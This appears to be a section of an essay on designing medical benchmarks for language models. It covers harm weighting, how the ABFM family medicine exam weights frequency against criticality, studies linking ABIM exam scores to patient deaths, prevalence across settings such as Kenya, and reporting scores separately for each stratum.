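Research can measure how often a missed stroke leaves someone disabled, but how many needless trips to hospital are as bad as one missed stroke depends on what people value. Those who answer for the patients, such as a health service or regulator, should set that number, rather than the model's developer, who has an interest in the result. They should take advice from doctors and from patients, who bear the harm, and decide before seeing the scores.

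Wu and colleagues chose their weights (1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe) by searching for values at which small changes would barely alter the models' ranking. That makes the ranking less sensitive to disagreement about the weights, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Twenty-nine physicians, mostly specialists, rated the harms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and reflect practice at academic hospitals. They told the physicians to ignore costs to the health system, which a public health service might want to count.

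### Frequency and danger in a family medicine exam

The American Board of Family Medicine has faced the same choice for its certification exam. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) compared the exam's 16 content categories with a 2012 national survey of visits to family doctors. A panel also rated how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition correctly. The researchers then calculated each category's share of the exam under seven weightings, from frequency alone to criticality alone. The table shows five of the categories.

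| Category | Exam | Frequency alone | Criticality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 12% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Respiratory | 13% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Muscles and joints | 12% | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| Nervous system | 3% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| Eyes, ears and other senses | 2% | 4.1% | 6.4% |

The exam's percentages across all 16 categories correlated at 0.90 with frequency and 0.50 with criticality. The board would have to move about 13% of the questions to other categories to match frequency exactly, and about 26% to match criticality. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the exam represents family practice well but could give slightly more weight to critical topics.

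The exam's percentages agree with frequency partly because the board had based them on an earlier round of the same survey. The agreement also doesn't show whether the exam matches the frequency of individual diseases, and O'Neill and colleagues note that their conclusion depends on the questions in each category being representative.

In the criticality column, muscles and joints oddly count as almost twice as critical as the heart and circulation, because the researchers added up the ratings of all the diagnosis codes in each category. A category with many codes therefore gets a large share even if each condition is fairly harmless.

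They also added frequency and criticality together, whereas Naidoo's formula for exam questions multiplies them. A grave disease that doctors almost never see still gets substantial weight under addition but almost none under multiplication. Addition suits an exam that must cover a wide range of knowledge, but estimating the total harm from a model's errors with a benchmark requires multiplication.

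The board has since added risk to the patient to its calculation. In *Developing Content Domain Weights for the 2025 Family Medicine Certification Scale*, O'Neill, Stelter and Newton (2025) used 927 family doctors' ratings of how often they perform 202 clinical activities and how much a mistake would endanger the patient. They gave the two ratings equal weight, and the board rounded the results to the nearest 5%. Both papers describe the final percentages as a policy decision, and the 2019 paper adds that the question "will not have an empirical answer".

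### Can an unmatched test predict performance?

A test can be useful without matching practice if people who do well on it also do well with patients. Only 1.91% of the questions on the internists' exam were about high blood pressure, but there is evidence that internists who do well on it also do well with patients. Bradley Gray, who led the comparison of that exam with practice, also led *Association Between Primary Care Physician Diagnostic Knowledge And Death* (2021). The study covers 1,410 general internists and 48,632 visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people.

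Each visit was for a new problem, such as dizziness, that could be a sign of a condition doctors are prone to misdiagnose. ABIM's *Strong Link Between Diagnostic Knowledge and Avoiding Death* lists 13 such conditions, few of them rare, including stroke, pneumonia, heart failure and appendicitis. The researchers compared patients of doctors who scored in the top and bottom thirds on the exam's diagnostic questions, adjusting for differences in patients and practices.

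| Outcome within 90 days | Average per 1,000 visits | Difference, top third minus bottom third | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 7 | −2.9 | −5.0 to −0.7 |
| Hospital stay for a related condition | 11 | −4.1 | −6.9 to −1.2 |
| Emergency visit for a related condition | 14 | −4.9 | −8.1 to −1.6 |

The effect of diagnostic knowledge could be much smaller than these differences suggest. The study was observational, so doctors with high scores may have had healthier patients or better specialists nearby, in ways the adjustments missed. Diagnostic knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 2.9 deaths when the average is 7, especially since the count includes deaths from every cause.

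Later studies by ABIM's researchers support the same conclusion. *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (ABIM, 2024) reports that exam scores predicted the outcomes of patients treated by nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors, while ratings from the end of their training did not. ABIM (2025) reports a study of over 4,000 hospital doctors who took its newer open-book test. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 hospital stays than patients of those in the bottom quarter.

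*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a critique of the open-book study, points out that the outcomes date from the two years before the doctors took the test, that the doctors had volunteered for it, and that three of the four authors work for ABIM. The timing seriously weakens any claim that the test improves care, but is less of a problem for the claim that it measures skill. The critique also reports that doctors in the middle two quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths than those in the bottom quarter. The test therefore identified the weakest doctors but hardly distinguished the others. A benchmark with the same limitation would be little help to a hospital choosing among the best models.

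Even if these results are right, they support using an exam that doesn't match prevalence only to rank doctors, not to predict how many patients each will diagnose correctly.

### Is there similar evidence for models?

No one appears to have shown that language models with higher benchmark scores lead to better outcomes for patients. On the checklist for medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a benchmark gets full marks on one item only if its developers offer some evidence, even from small-scale validation, of a link between scores and clinical performance.

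The available evidence mostly compares one test with another. Alaa and colleagues found almost no correlation between seven models' rankings on MedQA and on hospital notes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models in Chinese in three parts, covering knowledge of guidelines, standardised cases and real-world laboratory scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 on guidelines but from 0.182 to 0.447 on the real-world scenarios, and the models' ranking changed between parts. The guideline scores were so close together that they could hardly have predicted the results on the other two parts.

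Patients' outcomes also depend on what people do with a model's advice. In the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, models given full descriptions identified the condition 95% of the time, but members of the public using those models identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute about half of this gap to differences that a better benchmark could capture. The rest arises from how people use the advice, so changing the case mix would not remove it.

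Expert opinion of a model's advice can also mislead. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that academic reviewers preferred health workers' treatment plans when a model had helped with them. But physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of the conditions tested.

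A study like Gray's would be hard to do for models. Researchers would need about 13,000 visits per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.9 deaths per 1,000 visits between two models. Showing that benchmark scores predict outcomes would take many models, each with thousands of patients.

### Whose prevalence?

Matching one country's prevalence can remove diseases that are common elsewhere. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024) reports that neglected tropical diseases affect 1.7 billion people. A benchmark matched to American doctors' offices would contain almost none of these diseases. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises Kenyan researchers' critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of simulated health conversations. The researchers objected that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases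 and makes Western assumptions about care. They proposed basing a benchmark on clinical guidelines instead, but did not run one.

A benchmark that matches prevalence in the wrong place can leave out diseases that are common where the tool is used. For a clinic in Kenya, matching local patients would bring these diseases in. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic assistant for East Africa, uses 50 conditions weighted by their estimated incidence there. Malaria, HIV and tuberculosis are among the most heavily weighted. But the weights run only from 3 to 5, so the most common condition counts less than twice as much as the least common. Eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, has the same weight as malaria, which suggests that the weights partly reflect severity.

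Location can change which answer is right, as well as how much weight each disease should get in a benchmark. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Nairobi clinics, told graders of the care to keep in mind which diseases are common locally, including HIV and its associated infections. A grader who applied American base rates might mark a sensible Kenyan diagnosis as wrong.

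The objection to matching prevalence is harder to answer for small groups within a population. Suppose a model is right for only 50% of patients in a minority group that makes up 2% of a clinic, and for 90% of everyone else. On a benchmark that matches the clinic's population, it scores 89.2%, only 0.8 points lower than if it served everyone equally well. That score correctly forecasts the model's accuracy across the clinic but hides a serious failure in the minority group. Giving the group more weight would make the failure more visible, but the total would no longer be a forecast for the clinic, so the benchmark should report a separate score for the group.

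### Reporting each stratum

A reasonable compromise is to report accuracy for each stratum, with a weighted total for each named setting. The table does this for Models C and D, assuming that 2% of patients in a general practice and 20% in an emergency department have dangerous illnesses.

| | Minor illnesses | Dangerous illnesses | Total, general practice | Total, emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
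| Model C | 95% | 50% | 94.1% | 86% |
| Model D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each total is a forecast for one setting, and the separate scores show Model C's weakness even where it is not visible in the total. Readers can also apply their own harm weights. The benchmark's makers can publish the scores by stratum, and each clinic can weight them to match its own patients. Raman and colleagues propose a similar division of work for their BenchmarkCards, in which the makers describe a benchmark once and users check its assumptions against their own setting. Their sample questions cover who wrote the cases and whether the cases are complete, but not the mix of diseases, which would be a useful addition.

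The main drawback of measuring each stratum separately is the number of cases required. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 250 cases per stratum, so 20 strata need about 5,000. With NOHARM's ten original cases per specialty, the margin would be about 25 points. Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variants of each NOHARM case, but models perform so similarly on variants of the same case that all 1,100 versions provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases.

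Scoring the cases also takes a lot of expert time. NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings for its 100 original cases, so 250 cases in a single stratum would take about 32,000 ratings by the same method. Benchmark makers could reduce this work by simplifying the scoring and by using broader strata for all but the most dangerous diseases.

Reporting more scores also makes misleading results more likely. If researchers compare two equally good models on 20 independent strata at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one stratum will show a significant difference. A company could also advertise the total from whichever setting makes its model look best. Benchmark makers can limit both problems by naming the settings, weights and main comparisons before they test any model.
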